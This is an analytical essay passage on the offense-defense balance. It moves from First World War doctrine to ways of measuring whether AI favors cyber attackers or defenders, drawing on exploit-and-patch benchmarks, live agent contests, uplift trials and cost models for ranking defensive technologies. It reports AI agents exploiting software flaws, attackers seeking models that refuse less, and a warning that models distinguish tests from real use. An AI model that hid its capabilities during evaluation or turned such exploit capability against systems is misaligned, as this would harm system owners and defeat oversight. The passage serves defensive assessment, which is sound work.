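Van Evera blames a "cult of the offensive" that spread through armies and the public. Joffre declared before the war that the French army knew no law but the offensive. British and French officers argued that high morale could overcome firepower, and that attacking raised morale. This argument is hard to refute with casualty figures, because its supporters can always blame a failed attack on low morale.

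Jack Snyder's 1984 book *The Ideology of the Offensive* looks instead at what armies gain as organizations. An army that plans to attack can choose the time and place, which makes planning easier, and it can ask for more money and more independence from politicians. French professional officers also feared that politicians would replace much of the standing army with reservists. They considered reservists fit mainly for defense, so a doctrine of attack protected the kind of army they wanted.

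The German record only partly fits Snyder's account. Schlieffen wanted a larger army for his offensive, and Zuber thinks he wrote his famous memorandum mainly to argue for one. But the Prussian War Ministry, which was as much a military organization as the General Staff, resisted expansion for years, partly because it feared that reservists would dilute the army's quality.

Keir Lieber, another political scientist, thinks there was no such error to explain. In *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), he argues that German leaders didn't misjudge modern war or count on a blueprint for quick victory. Schools History's summary of the article, *Lieber (2007) on new Primary Source materials*, says they went to war to dominate Europe, knowing the war would almost certainly be long and bloody.

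1914-1918-online supports some of this. It finds that great illusions about the war were "certainly not rampant", and that Moltke tried to build up stocks for a long war until the War Ministry stopped him. But it describes a true cult of the offensive, and reports that German leaders who disagreed about how long the war would last all wanted to open it with a powerful attack. They could have expected a long war if the attack failed and still overrated its chances.

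Germany could also have had a reason to attack without believing that attack was easy. Its General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Russia would be too strong to beat. Suppose Moltke gave Germany a 40 percent chance of winning in 1914 and a 20 percent chance in 1917. If he was sure war was coming, 1914 was the better year, even though he expected to lose. If he thought peace might last, and valued it at 70 percent of a victory, waiting was better unless he put the chance of a later war above 60 percent. An assessor can't infer a general's view of the offense-defense balance from his decision to attack, because the decision also depends on what he thinks will happen if he waits.

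Mistaken beliefs about the balance can make waiting look more dangerous. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, describes a surprise attack that turns a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. If conquest requires a three-to-one advantage, neither side can conquer the other before or after the surprise. If it requires only 1.5 to one, whoever strikes first can win the war. Officers who believed the lower figure had far more reason to hurry.

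Staying on the defensive was also hard for the Allies, because by late 1914 Germany held most of Belgium and part of northern France, and they had to attack or leave it there. ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), a series of essays on a military history blog, argues that armies had tried letting the enemy wear himself out with attacks and failed, and that nobody could have broken the trench stalemate within the constraints of the time. If so, better judgment before 1914 might have kept the war from starting, but it wouldn't have given either side a way to win without heavy losses.

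### Four technologies put to the test

Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, also tests the broader theory that technology shifts the balance between attack and defense and so makes war more or less likely. He examines four cases: railways, the new artillery and small arms of the late nineteenth century, tanks, and nuclear weapons. According to the theory, railways and tanks should have favored attackers because they increased mobility, while artillery, small arms and nuclear weapons should have favored defenders because they increased firepower.

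The predictions did badly. According to Damon Coletta's review *War and the Engineers* in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Lieber finds in case after case that states could use mobility for defense as well as offense, and that attackers could find ways around firepower. He concedes that technology occasionally favors one side, but concludes that beliefs about the offense-defense balance have little effect on whether wars start.

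Coletta objects that Lieber tests equipment alone, while Van Evera's theory is about equipment together with doctrine. Lieber defends his choice because equipment is easier to measure and, he argues, strong armies soon learn how best to use what they have. The second claim looks doubtful, because after 1914 several strong armies took more than three years to learn how to attack a trench system. Coletta points to the German army between the world wars, which had to reorganize and experiment before its tanks achieved much.

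These four cases are strong evidence against labeling a technology offensive or defensive based on its main physical property, though they can't settle what causes wars. For example, classifying railways as offensive because they increase mobility would have been correct for the war of 1866 but wrong for the Battle of the Marne in 1914.

### How attacks succeeded again in 1918

On March 21, 1918, the German army broke into the British lines, and within two weeks it had advanced as much as 60 kilometers, farther than any army had in the west since the trenches formed. It had very few tanks. A short, violent bombardment hit British guns and headquarters as well as trenches, and small groups of infantry bypassed strongpoints. These were changes in what Biddle calls force employment. Numbers also helped, because peace with Russia had freed dozens of German divisions.

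Defensive tactics had also changed. Earlier in the war the Germans had begun to hold their front line thinly and counterattack from farther back, a method that Combat Studies Institute (1981) calls the elastic defense-in-depth. Much of the defender's advantage by 1917 therefore came from tactics, and an assessor who credited all of it to the machine gun would have overestimated the gun's effect.

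The March offensive still didn't win the war. *The German Offensives, 1918* criticizes the Germans for attacking in diverging directions without a clear objective, and traces much of the failure to one army that never broke through. The Germans also faced the same problem as in 1914. As they walked farther from their railheads, over ground ruined by years of shelling, more Allied reserves arrived by train. New tactics had largely solved the problem of crossing the first few hundred yards, but soldiers advancing on foot were still slower than reserves moving by rail.

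From August the Allies did better with a series of limited attacks. When German reserves arrived, the Allies often stopped and attacked somewhere else. They also had hundreds of tanks and better methods of aiming artillery, and their opponent was exhausted, so nobody can say how much of their success was due to tactics.

### Data that would have given a better answer

An assessor in 1910 could have reached a better forecast than most general staffs did, with figures that they already had.

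| Available by 1910 | Reasonable inference | What could still change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shots that defenders can fire while infantry cross the last 300 yards | Charges against trenches will be very costly | Artillery that keeps defenders down, or infantry that advances in small groups |
| Trains per day behind the defender, and the attacker's marching distance from his railhead | Reserves will usually arrive before a breakthrough can spread | Damaged lines, or a defender who reacts late |
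| Soldiers available per kilometer of front | Armies will soon run out of flanks to go around | A quick advance through a neutral country |
| Duration and cost of the sieges of Plevna and Port Arthur | Fortified positions will take months to capture | Heavier guns, or a garrison short of food |

The third row can be worked out by dividing the number of troops by the length of the front. Bloch expected Germany to put more than a million men on its French front. Even spread along the roughly 700 kilometers from Switzerland to the North Sea, a million men come to more than 1,400 per kilometer. The Boers and the British never came close to that density over such a distance, which is why cavalry could ride around the Boers' flank to relieve Kimberley. South Africa was therefore a poor guide to flanks in France, even though its lesson about trenches carried over.

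Knowing the outcome makes it easy to choose the right figures. An honest assessor in 1910 would also have had to consider Japan's victories and Prussia's quick wins, and might reasonably have given a short war a one in four chance. Gavin (2017) warns that too many other things differ for anyone to compare technologies more than a century apart with much confidence. The Marne does not show that a new technology will favor defenders. But it is still useful to ask which part of an attack the new technology speeds up, and whether the defender can respond before the attacker has finished the slow parts.

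The last column of the table lists mostly things that people do with equipment, which an assessor can't learn from a specification sheet. In 1910, an assessor could have let the attackers in a peacetime exercise try anything, then recorded how many reached the trench and how long the defenders' reserves took to arrive. The exercise would have made the machine gun look unbeatable if the infantry always charged in lines, or harmless if the umpires awarded points for fighting spirit.

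## Estimating the effect before a technology is deployed

Assessors can stage exercises with AI before armies fight a war with it, just as an assessor in 1910 could have done with machine guns. The table lists four methods, roughly from least to most realistic.

| Method | What it can estimate | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Expert forecast | Anything, including adoption and attackers' responses | Any check before the forecast date |
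| Paired benchmark (attack and defense tasks on the same systems) | The share of flaws an AI can find, exploit and patch, and the cost of each | A live opponent, and the work of installing patches |
| Live contest | Success rates while the other side responds | Long campaigns and ordinary staff |
| Randomized trial of people with and without the tool | How much the tool changes what people can do | The other side |

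### Forecasts that someone can check

The US National Academies forecast, in what they call a rapid expert consultation, that AI will favor attackers in the near term and may favor defenders later. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the later shift toward defenders depends on investment and coordination. Co-author Paul England says the main task is to shorten the time between the two periods.

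The forecast is reasonable, but it gives no date for the change and no size for either advantage, so it would be hard to prove wrong. If defenders were ahead in 2027, someone could say that 2027 already counted as the long term. An assessor would learn more by asking each expert for numbers, such as how many of 200 hospitals would lose records to ransomware in 2028 with and without a new tool.

Experts may also disagree because they are judging different things. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI.

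### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

In a paired benchmark, researchers give an AI the same flawed software to attack and to repair. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, used 40 flaws in 25 real systems, with rewards of $10 to $30,485 attached to them. They set three tasks:

- To find a flaw, the AI gets the code without a hint and has to produce a working attack.
- To exploit a flaw, it gets a description and has to achieve a stated result, such as deleting another user's project.
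- To patch a flaw, it gets a description and has to change the code so that the researchers' own attack fails and the software still passes its tests.

They tested eight agents, each a model plus the program that lets it run commands, and allowed up to three tries per task. The table shows four of the agents.

| Agent | Found | Exploited | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
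| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |

Patching looks much easier than exploiting in the first three rows. The order reverses in the last row, although the model is nearly the same as in the row above. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that commercial coding agents come with tools for editing files, which help more with patching than with attacking. Some of the defensive advantage therefore comes from the software around the model, and attackers can use different software. The two Codex agents also refused on safety grounds 11 to 14 percent of the time, and attackers can look for a model that refuses less.

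Subtracting one score from the other doesn't give the defender's advantage. Codex with o3-high exploited 19 of the 40 flaws and patched 36, so there were at most four it could exploit but not patch. That would be an excellent result for defenders if somebody had already found all 40, but the agent found only five without help. Each successful find also cost about 20 times as much in model fees as a successful patch, while a successful patch cost about 30 percent less than a successful exploit.

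EVMbench, which OpenAI released with two partners in February 2026, applies the same three tasks to smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. It uses 120 flaws from 40 past security audits. The best agent found 45.6 percent of the flaws and exploited 72.2 percent of a smaller selected set. GPT-5.2 patched 90.2 percent when told which mechanism was broken. EVMbench concludes that the main bottleneck was discovery.

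*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the tasks of finding and exploiting flaws with more combinations of models and software. The best results were similar, at 47.5 percent for finding and 61.1 percent for exploiting. The researchers then tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after every model's release, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But when five agents tried to exploit each of the 22 flaws, with up to six hours per attempt, all 110 attempts failed.

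Memorization probably doesn't explain the failures, since the best agent's score for finding flaws was higher on the new cases than on the old ones. The exploit task was harder because agents got no hints and an attack counted only if it made a profit. Human thieves had already profited in all 22 cases, perhaps with AI's help. The 110 attempts covered only 22 different flaws. If each flaw counts as one independent trial, the chance that at least one of the five agents could exploit a similar flaw could still be as high as 13 percent. Stronger models have also come out since.

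### Newer tests, and the flaws that remain

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 250 repair tasks without telling them what the flaw is, where it is, or how many places need fixing. The best agent succeeds on 67 percent of tasks on the first try and on 79 percent within four tries. If each try had an independent 67 percent chance of success on every task, the agent would succeed on almost 99 percent within four tries. Most of the remaining failures must therefore come from tasks that the agent can rarely or never do, so running it again won't help much.

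A tool can score high and still leave a defender exposed. Suppose a network has 100 flaws, and each one that remains gives an attacker an independent 20 percent chance of getting in. If a tool fixes 90 of them, the attacker has an 89 percent chance of getting in through the ten that are left. If a tool fixes 99, the chance drops to 20 percent, although the tools' scores differ by only nine points. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) makes the related mathematical point that when a score can't go above 100 percent, the gap between expensive and cheap models eventually closes, but it may keep growing on an uncapped measure of the same ability. An assessor should therefore convert scores into the number of flaws left before comparing tools.

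*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) tests several agent systems, including one with GPT-6 Sol, on unpatched flaws that its authors had privately reported, and on 209 publicly known memory flaws and cryptographic challenges. Whether agents are better at attacking or repairing depends on the test environment, the system and the type of weakness, so the results don't support a general verdict for either side, even for one model. The study also checks whether further attacks succeed after a repair. This is a better test than repeating the original attack, because a real attacker can look for a way around the patch.

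### What an automatic patch costs

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports on a contest run by the US military's research agency. In the final, seven teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of code without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, of which the systems together found 54 and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and the average cost per task was about $152. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws.

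DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of a successful task of any kind, including demonstrating a flaw or correctly judging someone else's report, so it is not the cost of a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. Including the 11 patches for real flaws lowers this to about $6,600. Both per-patch figures overstate what a single buyer would pay, because seven teams did much of the same work, but $152 is too low to use as the defender's cost in a cost-exchange ratio.

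Someone also has to check the patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, had two simpler AI patching programs try to fix the 63 flaws, giving them attacks that demonstrated each one. The model fees came to $341. Checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, which at $100 an hour would cost about $8,000, more than 20 times the fees. The checking was necessary because some patches passed every automatic test but were still wrong.

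The contest also needs a baseline. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that a conventional fuzzer, a program that feeds another program unusual inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws with no AI model at all. The seven teams together found only 20 more than that. (The fuzzer had easier conditions, since the researchers ran it only on the parts of the software where the flaws could be reached.)

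Reliability mattered more than cleverness in the final ranking. The second- and third-place systems both stopped working partway through, and another team scored low on patching because of a bug in its submission system. Reliability matters in deployment too, since a hospital would get little use from a patching system that crashes in its first week, however good its patches are.

The 2025 organizers tested each patch against the attacks that all the teams had submitted, which is stricter than using a single attack. However, nobody attacked the patched software live. In an earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, teams attacked one another's programs.

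### When both sides play at once

*Cybersecurity AI*, the October 2025 study that reported near-parity between attacking and defending agents, tested agents against live opponents. It ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each, in which two teams started with identical vulnerable computers. On each team, one agent defended the team's computer while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

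| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the attacker never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

When success meant only patching the flaw, defenders did significantly better than attackers. Their advantage disappeared once they also had to keep services running, because defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) deals with the same problem by separately counting fake defenses, where an attack fails only because the patch broke the service.

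The contest was too small to show that attackers and defenders are equal. With services kept running, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from attackers ahead by 22 points to defenders ahead by 14. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and some of the study's authors work for the company that makes the agent software.

A bigger problem is that the attackers' and defenders' success rates don't measure opposite outcomes. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 computers, but only seven of the other 33 count as complete defenses. On the remaining 26, the defender either patched nothing or interrupted a service. The contest also can't show whether a defending agent prevents break-ins, because it had no undefended computers for comparison.

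### A trial of laboratory novices

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without a tool, so they have a comparison group from the start. Hong and colleagues reported a trial of this kind in February 2026 with 153 laboratory novices. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

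Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95 percent interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a cut of almost four-fifths to nearly a tripling. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling would need more than 300 people in each group. The result makes an enormous benefit from those models unlikely, since a tenfold increase would have meant about 50 people finishing instead of four. But the models dated from mid-2025, and the result can't rule out much greater help from current ones.

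### Why attacker uplift doesn't give a balance

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a tool than without it. Even a perfect measurement of attackers' uplift can't show which side a technology favors, because it leaves out the effect on defenders. If AI doubled the number of novices who could grow a virus, an assessor would still need to know how much it sped up detection and vaccine development. A finding that attackers get no uplift doesn't show that the technology favors defenders, since it may not help them either.

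An assessor could estimate a differential defensive benefit directly by running a trial with four combinations of attackers and defenders. These attackers' success rates are invented.

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% | 12% |
| Attackers with AI | 32% | 18% |

A study of attackers alone would find that AI raises their success rate from 20 to 32 percent, and a study of defenders alone would find that AI lowers that rate to 12 percent. If both sides will have AI, the relevant change is from 20 to 18 percent, a small gain for defenders. The October 2025 contest covered only the bottom right cell.

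Detecting such a small difference reliably would take about 6,000 attempts in each of the two cells. That may be practical when AI agents play both sides, but it is hardly practical with human participants. The trial would still hold the number of attempts fixed, so the assessor would have to estimate separately whether AI brings in more attackers.

### From the test to the field

In September 2026 Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) reports Chismon's two main reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. The first is that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while defensive work often has no clear point of success. The second is that defenders act on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage they were trying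 to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

The second reason seems stronger than the first. Patching does have a fairly clear signal of success, since the attack should fail and the software should still pass its tests. This is partly why agents score well on it. The signal is much weaker for changes to a whole network, such as blocking a suspicious user who may be a surgeon logging in from home. Some attackers have to be careful too, since a spy whose AI crashes a server may lose access that took months to get.

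GAO lists human authorization for consequential AI actions among its policy options. Human approval would reduce the risk of an outage, but if no authorized person is on shift overnight, a patch that would take 45 minutes could take 12 hours.

Tests can also overstate or understate the threat from attackers. According to *Sovereign by necessity*, the NCSC reported in March 2026 that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. Their activity was fairly easy to detect, so a score based only on steps completed would overstate the danger to a company that watches its network. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

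Attackers may also not need the skills that benchmarks measure, so a model that fails every exploit in a benchmark could still be useful to them. Martin reports that when AI models reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords on a large scale.

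After the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June 2026 that AI could transform cyber operations within months, software makers issued patches at record rates, and by late September observed attacks had not risen comparably. This is some evidence against an immediate surge in attacks. It is weak evidence that defenders are winning, because a few months is a short time, some intrusions take longer than that to discover, and a patch protects only the organizations that install it.

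### From test scores to expected loss

Suppose a health ministry is considering an AI tool that repairs known flaws on hospital servers. Attacks cost its hospitals $10 million a year, and 30 percent of that, or $3 million, comes from attacks through software flaws. If the danger from a flaw is proportional to the time it stays open, the yearly loss from these attacks with the tool is

loss = $3 million × g × [1 − a × s × (1 − d/491)]

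Here g is the number of attempts through flaws relative to the baseline, which can change because attackers can use the tool too. The other variables are a, the share of hospitals that adopt the tool; s, the share of flaws it fixes without breaking anything; and d, the average number of days until a fix is in place. The 491 days is the average time to patch in health care, according to an official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, who put other sectors at 60 to 90 days.

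The central value for s is the 67 percent from CWE-bench, and the high value is the 90 percent from BountyBench. The low value is about 40 percent, which is 90 percent multiplied by 11/25, because only 11 of the 25 defenders that patched a flaw in the October 2025 contest kept all services running. The figures for adoption, attackers' response, and the shortest and longest delays are assumptions.

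| Input | Unfavorable | Central | Favorable | Yearly benefit when only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopt (a) | 10% | 30% | 80% | −$0.40 million to +$0.98 million |
| Attempts through flaws (g) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | −$0.76 million to +$0.49 million |
| Flaws fixed (s) | 40% | 67% | 90% | −$0.25 million to +$0.19 million |
| Days until fixed (d) | 245 | 90 | 7 | −$0.24 million to +$0.11 million |

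With all the central values, the tool fixes two-thirds of the flaws it meets and cuts the delay by more than 80 percent, yet the benefit is almost exactly zero. Most hospitals don't have it, and they all face a fifth more attempts. If every input is unfavorable, losses rise by $1.4 million a year, and if every input is favorable, they fall by $2.1 million. (None of this includes the price of the tool.)

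Adoption has the largest effect, followed closely by attackers' response, and a paired benchmark measures neither. Doubling adoption to 60 percent would improve the central result by about $0.6 million, compared with about $0.3 million for a tool that fixed every flaw. This ranking depends on the ranges used. If the ministry could require every hospital to install the tool, adoption would no longer be uncertain and attackers' response would matter most.

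The estimate also assumes that every day of exposure is equally dangerous. If attackers strike only in the first 30 days after a flaw becomes public, and every hospital takes the average time to patch, cutting the delay from 491 days to 90 would prevent no attacks. The hospitals would lose an extra $0.6 million a year to the additional attempts, no matter how many of them adopt the tool or how well it scores. Before paying for a better tool, the ministry should find out when attacks on a newly published flaw usually arrive and how many of its hospitals could install a fix before then.

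## Ranking technologies by defensive benefit

A hospital manager can use an estimate of one tool's defensive benefit to decide whether to buy it. Funders have a harder job because they must choose between technologies that may protect against dangers as different as ransomware and pandemics. The best-known proposals identify which kinds of technology to favor but don't explain how to rank two candidates.

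### What the main proposals look for

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants society to speed up the development of technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and to do so without giving more power to central authorities, a condition he repeats in *d/acc* (2025). A vaccine that any modern hospital could make from public instructions would meet both conditions, while a system that stopped attacks by recording everyone all day would meet only the first.

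Buterin applies this criterion by looking for candidates in four areas: physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and information. His examples include air filters, hardened operating systems and tools that help people live without long supply chains. He concedes that some technologies fall on both sides and that their roles can change over time, but he considers these edge cases. However, many of the candidates funders see, such as flaw-finding software, are edge cases. The criterion also labels technologies without quantifying their benefit. If one company's automatic updates would prevent $20 million of losses and an open alternative would prevent $15 million, the criterion doesn't determine whether decentralization is worth the additional $5 million in losses.

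Buterin has a separate proposal that does produce numbers. In deep funding, his method for dividing money among public projects, jurors judge whether project A or project B is more valuable to a given outcome, and by how much. Each juror answers a small random sample of these questions, and competing AI models fill in the rest. He prefers narrow comparisons because people are bad at broad ones. In a study he cites, people would pay about $80 to save either 2,000 or 200,000 birds. But deep funding's scores measure what jurors believe, so if most jurors overrate a product, the models that best match their answers will also score it too high.

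In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) consider the order in which technologies arrive, and suggest delaying those that increase a particular risk and speeding up three kinds that reduce it, namely defenses, safety improvements and substitutes. Their model is low-emission energy, such as solar panels, which can replace a coal plant but don't protect anyone from its emissions. A forum post about the paper, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), gives the idea a new name.

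A funder applying this approach must be able to predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as one way to generate options to consider further. They don't provide a measure of benefit, but one is easy to calculate from the timing. Suppose a new attack tool will arrive in 2030 and cause $100 million of losses a year until a defense arrives in 2033. Bringing the defense forward to 2032 saves $100 million, and so does delaying the attack tool until 2031. If the defense would arrive in 2029 anyway, bringing it forward to 2028 saves nothing.

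Buterin's first essay said little about holding back any technology. The criticism he found most compelling came from people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, before defenses are ready. He has since supported legal liability for harm done with AI. If that proves too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This brings him closer to the position of Sandbrink and colleagues.

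Lohn covers only AI's effects on cyber conflict, but in much more detail. He considers 18 arguments about offensive and defensive advantage and 48 propositions about what cyber conflict is like. AI's effect on each can depend on how capable AI becomes and who has access to it. He identifies 44 possible effects, some of which could favor either side, and calls his assessments preliminary. Adding up the effects on each side would be misleading, because it would give "more code to protect" the same weight as "fewer human weak links".

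Lohn's analysis can help a funder choose between two tools. He observes that installing a patch usually takes much longer than writing it, so AI can probably help defenders more by testing patches than by writing them. Suppose a patch takes five days to write and 90 days to test and install. A tool that halves the writing time saves two and a half days, while one that halves the testing and installation time saves 45.

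He also points out that defenders can run large AI models on their own networks, whereas an intruder has to use small ones or risk being detected. That is a reason to favor tools that detect intruders. It doesn't apply to tools that search public code for flaws, since attackers can run those on their own computers.

### Predicting the direction from the task

The kind of task a technology improves can also suggest which side it will help. If both sides get better at finding vulnerabilities, defenders should benefit where they can fix them, because the vulnerabilities eventually run out, but should be worse off where they can only monitor them, because their attention is limited.

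Software flaws are holes that defenders can plug, but the supply doesn't run out. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out, new features introduce flaws, and so can security fixes. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month. Each month the defender finds and fixes 20 percent of the flaws that remain, and an attacker independently finds 20 percent of those he doesn't already know about. In the long run, the attacker has about 22 flaws he can use. If both sides find 50 percent a month instead, he has about seven. (In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better search can help attackers at first, but there each side searches only once.)

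So the prediction still holds if new flaws appear at a steady rate, but it is less likely to hold if that rate rises. Lohn expects AI to speed up programming and leave defenders with more code to protect. If programmers add 30 flaws a month instead of ten, the attacker has 20 usable flaws even with the better search, and the defender has gained almost nothing.

Some old medical devices have vulnerabilities that nobody can patch, so a hospital can only monitor them. Suppose a hospital has 100 of these devices and enough staff to monitor 20. If an attacker can find only 20 of the devices, about 16 of those will be unmonitored. If he can find all 100, 80 will be unmonitored, even if the hospital knows about every one. A better search tool would therefore help the attacker in this example, unless AI can also do the monitoring, as Lohn thinks it might. Before funding such a tool, an assessor should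 find out whether defenders need help finding vulnerabilities or monitoring the ones they already know about.

The same reasoning applies to classifiers, programs that determine whether something is genuine or allowed. If the item itself contains enough information to judge it, a better classifier favors the defender. For example, a platform that bans pictures of guns for sale can judge each picture from the image alone. A gun seller with a copy of the classifier could try altered pictures until one passed. If the classifier has a 1 percent chance of missing each picture, 100 tries give him a 63 percent chance of success. If it has a 0.01 percent chance, his chance of success falls to about 1 percent, and a copy of a perfect classifier would not help him.

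A better classifier can help forgers when an item's authenticity depends on facts outside the item. For example, an email is from your bank only if the bank sent it, and a criminal can copy the bank's wording. He can test his drafts against a program that detects fakes by their style and change whatever it flags. If the program judged style perfectly, he could use it to write a perfect imitation. Keeping the program secret would slow him down, but the bank would do better to sign its emails digitally instead of relying on appearance, so that customers' computers can check the sender. Buterin describes a similar method for identity, in which people prove they hold a signed passport without revealing whose it is. Funders worried about forgery should probably prefer signatures to detectors.

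### Putting candidates on one scale

These predictions give the direction of an effect but not its size, and a ranking needs both. It also needs to cover the same country, period, and kinds of loss for every candidate, and count the same parties' costs. If one applicant counts losses worldwide and another counts only those at British hospitals, the first may rank higher even if its product is worse.

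For each candidate, the assessor then estimates the expected loss averted:

loss averted = B × [1 − g × (1 − a × s)]

B is the baseline loss from the danger in question, and g is the number of attempts divided by the baseline number. Reach, a, is the share of B that the technology covers, and s is the share of the covered loss that it prevents. Dividing the result by the total cost gives the loss averted per dollar. The assessor should count only how much sooner the money makes the technology available. If a company would have sold the same product a year later without a grant, the grant buys one year of protection.

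Every uncertain input needs low, central and high values. The assessor should also record separately how attackers could use the technology. The formula includes their expected response in g, but an average can hide a small chance of disaster, and some misuse causes no dollar loss. The record should include the multiple of baseline attempts at which the benefit disappears, 1 / (1 − a × s).

### Three candidates for $10 million

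Suppose a government can spend $10 million on one of three technologies to reduce losses over the next three years, and nobody would otherwise deploy any of them in that time. The options are software that installs patches automatically, a network that sequences wastewater to find new viruses, and a stricter phone check that makes it harder for scammers to open fake accounts. All the inputs are invented, with low and high values in parentheses.

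| | Automated patching | Outbreak sequencing | Stricter phone verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline loss (B) | $100 million | $300 million ($100–500 million) | $200 million |
| Reach (a) | 50% (20–80%) | 20% (5–35%) | 60% (40–80%) |
| Share prevented (s) | 60% (40–80%) | 25% (10–40%) | 10% (0–20%) |
| Attempts (g) | 1.1 (1.0–1.2) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Loss averted | $23 million | $15 million | $12 million |
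| Loss averted per dollar | $2.30 | $1.50 | $1.20 |
| Range per dollar | −$1.04 to $6.40 | $0.05 to $7.00 | $0 to $3.20 |

The 60 percent for patching is a little below the best agent's 67 percent on CWE-bench because some fixes will arrive too late. The baseline for sequencing is a 3 percent chance of an outbreak that costs $10 billion. Sequencing's reach is the chance that the network raises the alarm before doctors do and that officials act on it. The phone check prevents little because many scammers would pay more for accounts or switch to email. The low end of each range combines all the unfavorable values and the high end combines all the favorable ones, so the truth is unlikely to lie near either end.

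The separate record would include two ways patching can help attackers: criminals can compare patched software with the old version to find the flaw, and anyone who broke into the update system could reach every customer. Attempts would have to rise to 1.43 times the baseline to cancel the benefit of patching. Sequencing offers attackers little, except perhaps knowledge of where nobody is sampling. The phone check offers scammers nothing directly, but it creates a list linking accounts to phone numbers, which a thief could steal or a government could use to identify its critics. That list would count against the phone check under Buterin's condition about central power, although the dollar figures do not reflect this problem.

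With the other inputs at their central values, patching ranks first only if it reaches organizations that account for more than about 38 percent of the losses. If its reach is only 32 percent, the share of UK businesses with a policy of prompt updates, patching averts about $11 million in losses and falls from first place to last.

### Which unknown to measure first

Measuring an input helps only if the result could change the decision, so the most uncertain input isn't necessarily the most worth measuring. Analysts can compare the unknowns by treating the low and high values of each as equally likely and holding the other inputs at their central values.

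With no further information, the government chooses patching and expects to avert $23 million. Suppose it could find out the reach of patching first. If the reach is 80 percent, patching averts $42.8 million and the government still chooses it. If the reach is 20 percent, patching averts only $3.2 million, so the government switches to sequencing, which averts $15 million. The switch gains $11.8 million and happens half the time, so learning the reach first is worth $5.9 million on average.

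| Unknown | Average gain from knowing it |
|---|---|
| Reach of patching | $5.9 million |
| Reach of sequencing | $1.6 million |
| Share of loss that patching prevents | $1.5 million |
| Chance of a major outbreak | $1.0 million |
| Share of loss that sequencing prevents | $0.5 million |
| Share of loss that the phone check prevents | $0.5 million |
| Attackers' response to patching | $0 |
| Reach of the phone check | $0 |

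The high estimate of the chance of an outbreak is five times the low one, but knowing the true chance would be worth only $1 million, and no study could determine it in time. Measuring how attackers respond has no value here because even with 20 percent more attempts, patching still averts $16 million, slightly more than sequencing does. If the range of estimates for attackers' response were slightly wider, it would be worth measuring.

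The government could estimate the reach of patching by offering the software to 50 organizations and checking how many still use it six months later. Suppose this pilot costs $200,000 and gives a perfect answer. The government would then expect to avert $28.9 million in losses over a full three years, but the pilot takes up a sixth of that time. That leaves about $24.1 million, or $23.9 million after paying for the pilot, which is only slightly better than choosing patching today. A twelve-month pilot would leave about $19 million, which is worse than choosing patching today. It might be better to start funding patching now and move the remaining money if few organizations install it.

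### The case against ranking

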